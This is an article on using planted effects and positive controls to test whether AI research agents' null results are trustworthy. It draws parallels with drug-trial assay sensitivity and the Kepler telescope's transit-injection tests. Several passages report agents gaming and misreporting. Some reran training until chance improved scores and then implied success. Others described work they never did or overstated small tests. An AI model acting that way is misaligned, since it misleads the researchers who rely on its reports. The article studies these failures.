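# Planted effects and positive controls for checking AI agents' experiments

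## Why a null result from an AI agent needs a positive control

A positive control is a test case with a known effect, used to check whether an experiment can detect it. For example, a laboratory measuring an enzyme in tissue extracts also measures a sample with a known amount of that enzyme added. If the instrument detects nothing in that sample, its zeros for the other samples are not evidence that the enzyme is absent. AI systems now run experiments largely by themselves, and their experiments need the same check, especially when they report finding no effect.

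A research agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that designs, codes, runs and writes up experiments with little human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave such agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote manuscripts. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline and request a more readable draft. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both manuscripts. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents had presented negative results as substantive findings, even though their tests were too small to support them.

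An agent's pipeline is everything between the question and the conclusion: the data, the treatment (whatever the experiment changes), the code, the measurement, the statistics and the interpretation. The agent makes choices at each stage, usually unsupervised. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), LLM agents chose the variables, the statistical model and the method of inference before submitting a report, with no human oversight. Experiments whose subjects are AI agents involve even more choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists, among many others, the model version, the sampling settings, the rule for retrying failed responses, the handling of refusals and the statistical test.

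Small analytical choices can determine the result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents analysed the same trading records from the New York Stock Exchange. Many measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own past, and among these, the choice between absolute and signed values moved the median estimate from +1.6% to −0.6% a year. A reviewer also cannot list every choice beforehand. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered 1,120 items from agents' analyses. About a third of them fell outside a fixed list of analytical choices, and one unlisted decision shifted a conclusion.

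### What "no effect" can mean

Suppose a research agent tests whether a filter that removes duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model more accurate. The agent trains one model with the filter and one without, and scores each on its own random draw of 500 questions. If the filtered model answers 80% correctly and the other 70%, anyone who doubts the gain can score both models again on new questions. A claimed improvement can be checked this way because it comes with something to test. The second scoring should use separate code, because rerunning a faulty scorer would repeat the error. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent whose scoring function returned a perfect error of 0.0 for any predictions at all.

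Now suppose the scores are 70.4% with the filter and 70.0% without, or 352 correct answers against 350. The agent reports a null result, or null, meaning that the experiment found no effect. At least three explanations would fit these same scores. Duplicates may do no harm to a model of this size. Or the filter may add 3 points of accuracy, but the sample was too small to show it. With 500 questions per model, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 3 points either way, and a standard significance test would detect the gain in fewer than one experiment in five. Or the pipeline may have been broken, because the setting that turns the filter on never reached the training script and both models learned from the same documents. A small sample and a broken pipeline both lead to a false null, which is a null reported when a real effect of the size in question exists.

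Rerunning the code does little to separate these explanations. If a setting never reaches the training script, every rerun will give the same null. If the sample was too small, a second experiment of the same size has the same poor chance of finding the gain and will probably seem to confirm the null. Pooling many runs on fresh questions amounts to a larger experiment and would eventually reveal a 3-point gain, but only if the filter was actually on. Giving the question to fresh agents is of limited help because copies of one model tend to make similar choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 87% of the agents using Anthropic's Sonnet model measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every agent using its Opus model used variance ratios.

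The final report is a poor guide too. A reader can see from it that the agent used 500 questions and suspect that this was too few, but the report will describe the filter as the agent meant to apply it, even if the filter failed. *FARS* (2026), which presents an automated research system, points out that an agent both runs the experiment and reports on it, so departures from the plan are hard to detect afterwards. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents reached divergent and often opposite conclusions. Even so, 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Most of those analyses may have been defensible, but a setting that silently failed would give a reviewer even less to object to.

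### Positive controls, negative controls and plants

Most research questions have no natural case with a known answer at hand, so someone has to make one. A planted effect, or plant, is a positive control that a person creates by inserting a known effect, property or bug into the data, the model or the code. In the filter experiment, the person checking could plant a gain of 10 points by changing 50 of the filtered model's wrong answers to right ones before the scoring script runs. If the pipeline still reports no effect over repeated trials, its scoring or statistics cannot detect even a large gain, and the original null is worthless. If it reports the gain, the scoring and statistics work for an effect of that size.

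The edited answers don't test the training script, because they were planted after that stage. A plant's entry point is the stage at which someone inserts it, and the plant tests only the stages that follow. To find out whether the filter was on, the person would have to plant something earlier, in the training data, such as a batch of duplicates large enough to lower accuracy by a known amount. A working filter would then have to raise accuracy.

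The size of a planted effect matters as much as where it is planted. Sensitivity is the probability that the pipeline reports an effect of a given size when it exists, and a pipeline that reliably detects an effect of 10 percentage points may nearly always miss one of 3 points. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) measured sensitivity by planting defence effects of up to 10 percentage points in security tests of LLM agents and counting how often each statistical procedure reported an effect, with 2,000 replicates for each size. In one setting, a procedure called the margin test detected 14% of 3-point effects and 99.2% of 5-point effects.

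A negative control tests whether the pipeline reports an effect where none exists. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* also includes negative controls, which are paired runs of one undefended agent that differed only in their random seed. A significance test at the 5% level found a difference in 3 of 52 pairs. That is about what chance would give, but the count is weak evidence because the pairs shared runs. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) adds that a negative control has to pass through the whole analysis, including the rules for selecting results. A positive control must do the same, since a selection rule can discard a real effect.

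Passing a negative control does not show that a null result is reliable, because a procedure that always returns "no effect" passes every negative control. Only a positive control can expose such a procedure. In two settings of the security study, the margin test never detected an effect when the experimenters had planted none, but it also never detected one when they had planted an effect of 10 points.

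Planting effects of several sizes can turn an agent's bare "no effect" into a calibrated null, which is a null result reported with the effect sizes that the pipeline has been shown to detect. For the filter, the agent might report that it found no gain, and that its pipeline detected planted gains of 10 points in 19 of 20 trials and planted gains of 3 points in 4 of 20. A real 10-point gain would then probably have shown up, unless a fault lies before the point where the plants enter the pipeline, but a 3-point gain remains quite possible.

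### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators faced the same problem long before research agents existed. In July 2000, the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which authorities in the European Union, Japan and the United States set common standards for testing medicines, endorsed a guideline on control groups called ICH E10. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) still lists it as in effect on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

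A clinical trial's finding of no difference is evidence only if the trial could have detected one. When one treatment beats another, the result itself shows that the trial could detect a difference. But when a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial, as designed and run, could not have shown that it does. A finding that a new drug performs as well as an established one has the same weakness, because the two drugs would also look alike if neither worked in that trial.

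FDA lists ways in which a trial can lose the ability to detect a drug's effect. Patients may not take the drug, they may have been going to recover without it, or careless diagnosis may let in people who do not have the disease. Each has a rough counterpart in an agent's experiment. For example, a filter that never switched on is like a drug the patient never took. Competent work does not always remove the problem. In depression, anxiety and several other conditions, drugs that many good trials have shown to be effective still regularly fail to beat placebo. A team that hopes to show no difference also has less incentive to fix errors that would hide one than a team that hopes to find a difference, because many such errors work in its favour. An agent that can finish its task by reporting a null result may be in a similar position.

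The guideline offers two ways to establish assay sensitivity. One is to show that earlier trials of similar design regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that the new trial closely followed their design and conduct. Research agents can rarely use this method. Most agent systems write new code for each task, as Zhou (2026) observes in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, so the pipeline behind a given null result has no record of past detections.

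The other way is a trial with three arms, in which some patients receive the new drug, some a placebo and some a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was able to detect an active drug, and the result is evidence against the new one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works. The known drug serves the same purpose as a planted effect in an agent's experiment, with the added advantage that it goes through the same trial at the same time as the new treatment. FDA applies the idea to safety as well, saying that a study meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it. However, a known drug with a strong effect shows little about whether the trial could have detected a weak effect.

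### How far agent research has adopted such checks

Medicine has had this rule for a quarter of a century. Research agents have nothing comparable, judging by *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues. They recorded what 24 working systems disclosed, most of them LLM agents for computational research. Twenty (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Only nine reported any method for checking that their ideas were new. Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the distance between producing a result and letting anyone check it.

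The survey discusses statistical power and notes that few agents verify that a comparison was clean. Although it is devoted to verification, none of its seven coded dimensions records whether a system ran a positive control, so it gives no adoption rate for them. Its checklist for reviewers, which includes baselines, preregistration and the number of attempts, also omits positive controls. The survey's percentages are rough because the sample is small and a second coder agreed with the first on only 60% of the novelty codes, compared with 90% of those for released materials.

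Individual projects have gone further. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, had AI agents write experiment scripts, and ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on any results. They also checked in advance that their main measure, hit accuracy in a shooting game, could distinguish between scripted players known to differ. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), a pipeline run by coding agents recovered all 100 signals the experimenters had injected into simulated detector data. This is reassuring for signals of those strengths, but because the pipeline missed none, the test cannot show the strength at which sensitivity begins to fall.

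Zhou planted 65 defects in the analysis tools of an astrophysics agent, and the system's automatic checks and AI code reviewer together stopped 64. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect, mostly for incomplete tests. This experiment tested the safeguards on code. A null result would need a test in which the new tool must recover a known signal from synthetic data, and that test remains optional in this system. In one case the synthetic data did not exist, the lead agent declined to generate any, and the tool went into use with a test on hand-picked tables. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that agents sometimes add controls unprompted, but the controls in its examples rule out rival explanations of an effect that the agent has already found.

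To check an agent's null result with plants, a researcher first finds where in the pipeline a real effect could get lost, and then plants known effects in the data, known properties in a model, or bugs in code and reports. The researcher chooses the size and number of the plants, calculates what the null then rules out, and keeps the plants hidden from the agent and out of the final results. Finally, the researcher takes precautions in case the agent can recognise a plant, and judges how much to trust the checked null.

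## Finding where the agent's pipeline could lose a real effect

Before deciding where to insert a planted effect, anyone checking a null result has to work out where a real effect could have disappeared. They do this by following the treatment through the agent's code and logs, from the line that switches it on to the sentence that reports the result, and asking at each stage what the output would look like if that stage had failed.

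The agent's written report can't replace its code and logs. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on directions that scientists had proposed for their own work. An automated judge found that 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or did not match its code or logs. The check was strict, because breaking one condition was enough to fail, and the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the most passes (11 of 15). Still, a paper that failed may report a null result for an experiment that the agent never ran, and a planted effect can't test an experiment that doesn't exist.

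Reading the files also turns up more failures. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, tried two automated judges on 50 agent runs in which human experts had marked the failures. One judge read only the transcript, in a single pass, and found 63.5% of the failures. The other could open the data and run the code, and found 80.7%. The second judge also followed a structured rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole gain.

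The table below lists seven places where an effect can disappear, roughly in the order in which the pipeline reaches them.

| Where the effect disappears | How it looks in the output | Plant that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment never reaches the code that runs | Treated and untreated runs differ no more than two runs of the same recipe | A large effect that depends on the treatment, such as a batch of duplicates that the filter has to remove |
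| The code applies the treatment wrongly | The treated run does worse than the untreated one, sometimes far worse | A small problem with a known solution, which a correct implementation has to solve |
| The script measures the wrong data or checkpoint (saved model) | The scores match those of an older run or of the untreated model | A checkpoint trained to give recognisable answers, which the scores have to reflect |
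| The metric cannot move | Every variant scores about the same, often 0% or 100% | Raw outputs made better or worse by a known amount before scoring |
| The agent makes too few runs | The difference is no larger than the usual gap between repeats of one recipe | Effects of the smallest size that matters, planted many times |
| The analysis counts crashes as failed ideas | Blank, zero or extreme scores, or fewer results than runs | A deliberate crash in some runs of a treatment that works |
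| The agent misreads the data | The results contain a difference that the conclusion omits or denies | A results file with a known effect in it |

Planting an effect early in the pipeline is a good first choice, because if the pipeline finds it, every later stage can carry an effect of that size. If the pipeline misses it, further plants can locate the fault. For example, if the pipeline in the filter experiment misses the effect of duplicates planted in the training data but finds a gain written into the model's answers, the fault lies in the filter, the training or the choice of checkpoint. Each early plant needs its own training run, while editing the answers takes almost no time or compute.

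### Treatments that never run or run wrongly

A setting can look right in every file and still do nothing. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible to a fixed loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For months its compiled code silently ignored a setting called window_size, and the human contributors missed it. Station, an agent system from Dualverse AI, discovered the fault by early 2026, although a person shares the credit for that entry and may have guided the search. Anyone who had tried a new window size before then would have found no effect, even though the configuration showed the new value. A planted effect would have exposed the fault, because setting window_size to a value extreme enough to harm training would have left the loss unchanged.

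*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs of a related contest by agents built on 18 models. Each agent had eight GPUs, no internet access and, in the longest runs, about eight days. The agents had to reduce the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 came closest to the record, at 2,726. Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the differences in their results to how they ran and interpreted their experiments.

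One of these models, Kimi K3, guarded against treatments that never reach the code. It edited the training script by replacing exact pieces of text, and its helper function stopped with an error unless the old text occurred exactly once. This prevented an edit that missed its target from being mistaken for a test of the idea. The check would not have caught the ignored window size, because in that case the text was correct but the compiled code did not follow it.

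When the treatment runs but contains a bug, a good idea often looks like a bad one. A poor final loss doesn't show whether the idea or its implementation is at fault. Grok 4.5 twice missed the benefit of row normalisation, a useful change to the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), because of scaling bugs in its own code.

Kimi K3 tried an optimiser called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the existing method. To find out whether the method or its own code was at fault, K3 wrote a small problem with a known solution, in which the optimiser had to recover a fixed matrix from noisy gradients. In 400 steps, plain gradient descent removed more than 99% of the error, while K3's version of SOAP removed only about a fifth. The SOAP updates were almost at right angles to the gradient. K3 traced the fault to a running average that its code carried over wrongly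 whenever SOAP changed coordinates. After K3 fixed this, the loss in real training fell to 3.57, still worse than the existing method, and K3 rejected SOAP.

The second rejection deserves more trust than the first, because the repaired code moved in a much better direction on the small problem. It does not prove that a correct SOAP would lose, since a subtler bug or poor tuning could explain the remaining gap. But the method is general and takes little effort. Before believing that a treatment does nothing, it is worth running the agent's own implementation on a case where a correct one has to succeed.

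An agent can also mislabel what it measured. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, an agent found that its code had changed unexpectedly. It suspected its subagents, which were copies of a model that it had started as helpers and that shared its working directory. It later told new subagents only to analyse and not to edit anything. If it had not noticed the change, it could have credited its scores to a recipe it never ran.

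### Metrics that cannot move

A broken metric hides the effects of both good and bad treatments. In an extreme case described in *AIRA_2*, the scoring function returned a perfect error score whatever the predictions were. Other broken metrics are harder to notice because they still produce plausible numbers.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model in Prime Intellect's runs, built a quick test on artificial data to compare versions of PSGD, a family of optimisers that rescale gradients with a learned matrix. The first version of the test set a target that no matrix could reach. The next version rescaled every candidate matrix to a fixed size before measuring it, but the target depended on that size, so a correct matrix would have failed like all the others. The agent recognised both faults and revised the test again. Then one candidate crashed, two more never ran, and the agent moved PSGD down its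 list of ideas.

Prime Intellect presents this among its examples of agents using small simulations to avoid expensive training runs. Dropping PSGD may have been sensible with many other ideas to try, but the episode is almost no evidence that PSGD does not help. A single positive control would have revealed the scaling fault at once, by checking whether the test gave a good score to a correct matrix calculated by hand.

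### Too few runs, and crashes counted as failures

To interpret a small difference, an agent needs to know how much the result varies when nothing has changed. Prime Intellect gave its agents an estimate of this noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs clustered near the top of the results. In 42 runs the agents also found that repeating one recipe with the same random seed changes the loss, because GPU calculations are not fully repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that compares two recipes on a shared seed can detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute. The runs that measured noise may have done better simply because stronger models tend to do both, but an agent's log should at least show where its noise estimate came from.

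Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the mean loss of eight training runs beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Agents could use fewer runs to decide which ideas to pursue, and many real gains were probably lost at this stage. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed and discarded gains too small to meet the threshold on their own. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

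Agents sometimes run small tests even when they have the budget for larger ones. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents proposed research directions close to those of the original researchers, then rejected the hypotheses using small datasets that the agents had assembled by hand or generated artificially. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. When an agent's report admits that the sample was small, the agent may therefore have known about the fault and had the budget to fix it. Lee and colleagues also list reducing a study's scope without being asked as a recurring weakness of their agents.

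Crashed runs need to be handled separately, because they give no evidence about the idea they were meant to test. According to Prime Intellect, weaker models took their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Kimi K3's code avoided this mistake by returning no score for any run that had not reached its last step. The person checking can compare the number of runs launched with the number of scores in the analysis, then find out how the code handled missing scores. If it replaced them with zeros or the worst possible loss, a treatment that helps but sometimes crashes will look useless.

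A null result can be correct for the recipe the agent tested but wrong after the recipe changes. Claude Opus 5 retuned the optimiser setting β2 after other parts of its recipe had changed, and set a record. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. A planted effect can't catch this problem, because the pipeline was working correctly when it produced the null. The agent has to report the recipe along with the null, and test the idea again when the recipe changes.

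### Known findings that agents missed

The cases so far come from agents trying to improve a number. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether agents could rediscover published findings. It gave each agent a question from a machine-learning paper, the datasets and the measure to use, but withheld the experimental design and the answer. The agent had to design the experiment, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model then split the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and matched them.

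The main set has 30 questions about the behaviour of language models, and each agent tried every question three times. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of the agent's claims that match the paper with the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46.7 and Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so the models are old and we can infer little from these scores about what current agents can do.

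The results also varied widely between attempts. On one question, Claude Code had a mean score of 66.7 and a standard deviation of 47.1, which implies that it scored 100 twice and zero once. A single attempt that finds nothing is weak evidence when the same agent may recover the whole finding on its next attempt.

Wang and colleagues traced each missed finding to a cause, using a language model to propose the cause and people to check it. They distinguish 12 causes in five groups:

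- **Planning:** the agent uses a different method from the original study, for example by leaving out a control condition, or answers a different question.
- **Implementation:** the code is unsound, for example because it never extracts the final answers and so gives 0% accuracy on every dataset.
- **Execution:** the agent uses very few samples, gets stuck in a loop, or stops before running the experiment.
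- **Analysis:** the agent runs the right experiment and misreads the data.
- **System:** software setup, calls to a model, safety filters, time limits or other parts of the system fail.

Most of these causes correspond to rows in the table above, but the planning failures do not. Together, planning failures and faulty conclusions made up most of the errors that Wang and colleagues found. Planted effects are of little use for catching planning failures, since an experiment that answers the wrong question may still detect every effect planted in it. The person checking has to compare the design with the question before planting anything. The counts may somewhat overstate the share of planning failures, because the instructions for classifying missed findings put any departure from the original method under planning and told the model to look for planning errors before analysis errors.

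One null result from the benchmark has several weak points. The experiment tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups, and the original study had found racial bias. An agent sent GPT-3.5 notes on 100 patients, each under five different race labels, but its code could read only 182 of the 500 answers. The agent found no significant differences and concluded that GPT-3.5 did not disproportionately predict higher costs or longer stays for any group.

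Each comparison needed two readable answers about the same patient, but the agent's code lost most of the data. If the reading failures were random, only about 13 of the 100 patients would have supplied a usable pair for any one comparison. About 80% of the comparisons were exact ties, and the agent suspected that its instructions had encouraged GPT-3.5 to ignore race, so the treatment may also have been too weak. Adding a fixed amount to the raw answers under one label would test both the answer-reading code and the statistics. Testing the instructions as well would require a model that was given a known bias before seeing the notes.

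It can also be hard to tell why an agent missed an effect. Another question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in a long prompt. The published answer is that accuracy is highest near the start and end and lowest in the middle. One agent reported only a decline towards later positions, which Wang and colleagues classed as a misreading because the agent had overlooked a slight recovery at the end. In another report on the same question, accuracy was 42.7% in the middle and 45.1% at the end, with 1,000 prompts in each group, and the agent's own test could not distinguish the two. An agent could therefore miss the recovery because it read the results carelessly or because it used too few prompts. Planting a much larger recovery in a results file would separate these explanations, because an agent that still reported a steady decline would be misreading the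 data.

Newer models still miss effects that exist. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI knew of one such method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

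Neither agent reported a null result. Both reran nearly identical training until they got better scores by chance, then implied success in their write-ups. An agent told to find an improvement may hide a failure this way, so a shortage of reported null results is not evidence that an agent's experiments are sensitive.

The clearest example of a false null came from a later model, Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. It tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and abandoned the method. SDPO was in effect a positive control that Epoch AI had not planted, and the agent's pipeline failed to detect its benefit. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test with a method based on a partial version of SDPO, which suggests that at least some of the gain was achievable. Faulty code or too few runs could have produced Fable 5.1's negative results, and running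 its implementation on a small problem with a known answer would help show which.

### How many of agents' nulls are false

None of these studies measures the share of agents' nulls that are false. The rediscovery benchmark comes closest. Its agents recovered between 37% and 49% of the published claims on average, but not every missed claim is a false null, because Wang and colleagues also count a claim as missed if the agent studied something else, stopped too early or left the point out of its summary. They also chose papers with clear, non-trivial findings. An agent working on its own ideas will probably test more ideas that don't work, so more of its nulls will be correct.

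The other studies do not give a rate of false nulls. Fei and colleagues sorted the failures in 800 agent runs into 45 patterns, which recurred across all eight tested combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. This shows that failures at every stage of research persist in models released well after those in the rediscovery benchmark. However, a single run can contain dozens of nulls or none, so a count of runs or failure patterns cannot be converted into a rate of false nulls. Neither can the count of 114 papers that failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check. Prime Intellect has published the full traces of its runs, which contain many abandoned ideas, but does not say how many would have worked.

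To measure the share of agents' nulls that are wrong, someone would have to draw a random sample of the nulls that agents report in ordinary work and repeat each experiment with correct code and enough runs to detect the effect. Until then, there is no general error rate to apply to an agent's null, so the person checking it has to test the pipeline that produced it.

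## Planting a known effect in the data

The data are usually the easiest place to plant an effect, because changing the data requires no new model and no change to the agent's code.

Suppose a research agent has the logs of 10,000 tasks that programmers gave to a coding assistant. For half of the programmers, the assistant had an extra instruction to run the tests before answering. The agent's pipeline works out how long each task took, drops tasks longer than an hour as abandoned, and compares the averages of the two groups. A typical task takes 20 minutes, and the agent reports that the instruction makes no difference. A check with planted data could go like this:

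1. Copy the raw logs and, in the copy, assign the labels "instruction" and "no instruction" at random. The original logs may contain a real effect that the agent missed, and shuffling the labels removes it. Shuffle whole programmers, not single tasks, because one programmer's tasks resemble each other and the pipeline has to cope with that.
2. Choose the entry point. The earliest one here is the end time of each task in the raw log. A later one is the table of durations, after the pipeline has dropped the long tasks.
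3. Duplicate the shuffled copy and add the effect to one of the two. For a saving of 5%, move the end times of the "instruction" tasks forward by one minute on average. Vary the saving from task to task, since a real instruction would help a lot with some tasks and not at all with others.
4. Run the agent's pipeline on both copies without changing any line of code, threshold or exclusion rule. If the agent also interprets the output, start it afresh with its original instructions and don't mention the plant. (Physicists sometimes keep plants secret even from their own analysts.)
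5. Compare the reported effect with the planted one. If the pipeline finds a saving of 40 seconds in the planted copy and a loss of 10 seconds in the other, then 50 of the 60 planted seconds came through.
6. Check whether the pipeline reports an effect in the copy without a plant, which is the negative control. A significance test at the 5% level will do so in about one shuffle out of 20, so repeat the procedure with new shuffles.

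The fifth step measures how much of the planted effect remains after the pipeline processes the data, which is different from whether the pipeline reports it. All 60 seconds may remain and the agent may still report no effect, because task times vary so much that a minute is hard to detect. More data would solve that problem, but it would not help if half of the planted minute disappears, because that is a fault in the code.

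The one-hour cutoff shows why the entry point matters. Suppose the instruction saves the most time on the longest tasks. A task that would have taken 70 minutes, and been excluded, now takes 55 minutes, so it counts and raises the average for the group given the instruction. The pipeline could then report no saving, or even a loss. An effect that shortens long tasks the most would reveal this problem if planted in the raw end times. It would not if planted in the table of durations, because the cutoff has already removed the long tasks from that table.

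Shuffling removes any bias in who got the instruction. If the more experienced programmers tended to get it, the original logs contain a bias that the shuffled copies lack. The shuffled copy without a plant therefore shows how often chance alone produces an effect, but not whether the pipeline can handle the bias. It also helps to add the same plant to a copy with the original labels and compare the result with the agent's original estimate.

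### Real records, simulated data or a known effect

Adding a signal to real records keeps their awkward features, such as missing values, outliers, odd formats and dependence between records. These often break an agent's code, so this method is the best default for checking a particular null result. The disadvantage is that the person planting the effect knows only what they added, not what else the records contain or which of the other effects the agent reports are real.

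In a simulated data set, the person planting the effect knows which variables affect each other and which don't. They can plant misleading patterns alongside real effects and generate a new data set for each trial. But the noise is only as realistic as the simulator. The gravitational-wave pipeline that recovered all 100 planted signals was searching simulated detector data, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would handle the disturbances in a real detector. Simulators also have bugs, which can hide the planted effect or make it too easy to find.

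The third choice is a real effect that other researchers have established. For the duplicate filter, the person could have the agent compare a model trained on all the data with one trained on a tenth of it. The second model should score worse, and this effect passes through training, scoring and analysis without anyone editing a file. A real effect can also test how the data were collected, which an effect planted after collection cannot do. However, an agent may remember a published effect from its training data and report it without finding it in the experiment.

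Suitable real effects are also scarce. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains why in studies of medical treatments. Even when a treatment is known to cause an outcome, the size of the effect may be very uncertain. A randomised trial may have measured it in patients unlike those being studied, and there are rarely enough known effects to cover a range of sizes. A known effect therefore works best as a first test, followed by planted effects of several sizes.

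### Choosing the entry point: the Kepler space telescope

Astronomers have studied where to insert a planted effect in more detail than anyone working on research agents. Between 2009 and 2013, the Kepler space telescope watched about 170,000 stars for transits, the slight dips in brightness when a planet passes in front of its star. The mission was mainly meant to measure how common Earth-size planets are around stars like the Sun, so the astronomers had to know how many planets their software missed.

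The software calibrated the pixels of each image, added up the pixels belonging to a star to get a brightness curve, and removed disturbances that many stars shared. It then filtered out the star's own regular variation and searched the curve for repeated dips.

Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I*, added the same artificial transits to 89 days of data at two points in the pipeline. They added one set to the calibrated pixels, so that it passed through almost the whole pipeline, and the other to the finished brightness curves, just before the software measured the strength of each dip. Any difference between the two sets' results had to come from the stages in between.

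On average, the pipeline barely weakened the planted transits. A transit that should have measured 10 times the noise level came through at 9.96 times. But in about 0.9% of the stars, the pipeline cut at least one transit from more than 10 times the noise to less than 5. About 80% of these cases came from its correction for temperature changes. Whenever the telescope turned, for example to send data to Earth, its temperature took time to settle, and the pipeline corrected the resulting drift in brightness. If a transit lasted more than eight hours and fell within 15 hours of the gap the turn left in the data, the pipeline treated it as drift and partly removed it.

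In roughly another 10% of the cases, the filter for regular stellar variation weakened the transits. In one star, the code that repairs cosmic-ray damage mistook two transits for damage and altered them. Only the transits planted in the pixels could reveal these losses, because the others were added after all the corrections. The losses were rare, but they could make it harder to detect the planets the mission team most wanted to find, since an Earth-size planet takes about 10 hours on average to cross a Sun-like star. The experiment could not show whether calibration also weakened or removed transits, because the pixels were already calibrated when the transits were planted.

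Whoever checks an agent's experiment should plant the effect before the first stage that could lose it and follow it through to the written conclusion. In the medical-cost experiment described earlier, a fixed amount added to the table of readable answers would have come through intact, because the code that lost most of the data had already run by that point.

The last stage, like the first, is easy to forget. After Kepler's software found a signal, a vetting step decided whether it looked like a planet. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) notes that an earlier estimate of how common planets are could not account for real transits that the software found but the vetting rejected. The Kepler team later measured this loss by vetting thousands of planted signals that the software had recovered, which was possible because they had replaced human vetting with an automatic procedure.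 In an agent's pipeline, the equivalent of vetting is the agent's reading of the results. That reading may differ between runs, so the person has to have the agent repeat it several times.

Planting a signal early in the pipeline takes more computation than planting it late. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) could plant only one signal per star at the pixel stage. For signals planted later, in the brightness curves, the Kepler team ran about 600,000 trials on each of some 100 stars and about 2,000 on each of some 30,000 more. The late plants showed which kind of noise made signals hard to recover from a star, and the early ones measured the loss over nearly the whole pipeline. This combination of a few early plants and many late ones also suits agents' experiments.

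The 2020 experiment planted planets in 146,295 stars, and the pipeline found 45,281 of them. This low overall rate (31%) says little by itself, because the astronomers had deliberately made many signals too weak to find, in order to see where detection begins to fail. The pipeline found 90–95% of the strong signals. That average hides differences between groups:

| Group | Share of strong signals found |
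|---|---|
| Planets with orbits of up to about 300 days | 95–96% |
| Planets with the longest orbits (up to 500 days) | 87–91% |
| Stars with little correlated noise | 97% |
| Stars with more correlated noise | 90% |
| The faintest stars | 81% |

In correlated noise, neighbouring measurements drift together, as they do when a star has spots. If an agent reports no effect in one group of records, checking that result requires planting effects in that group, because the detection rate averaged over all the records may be higher than the group's own rate.

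These detection rates also apply to only one version of the software. An earlier version added a test meant to reject false alarms. Coughlin, Mullally and colleagues (2015), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII*, report that a subtle flaw in the test removed a significant number of valid long-period signals, possibly including some near-Earth-size candidates from earlier catalogues. Planted transits showed that the search had become uneven across periods, and the team stopped using the test to reject signals. Agents rewrite their code far more often than the Kepler team did, and the old detection rates no longer apply once an agent changes its pipeline.

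### Making the plant realistic

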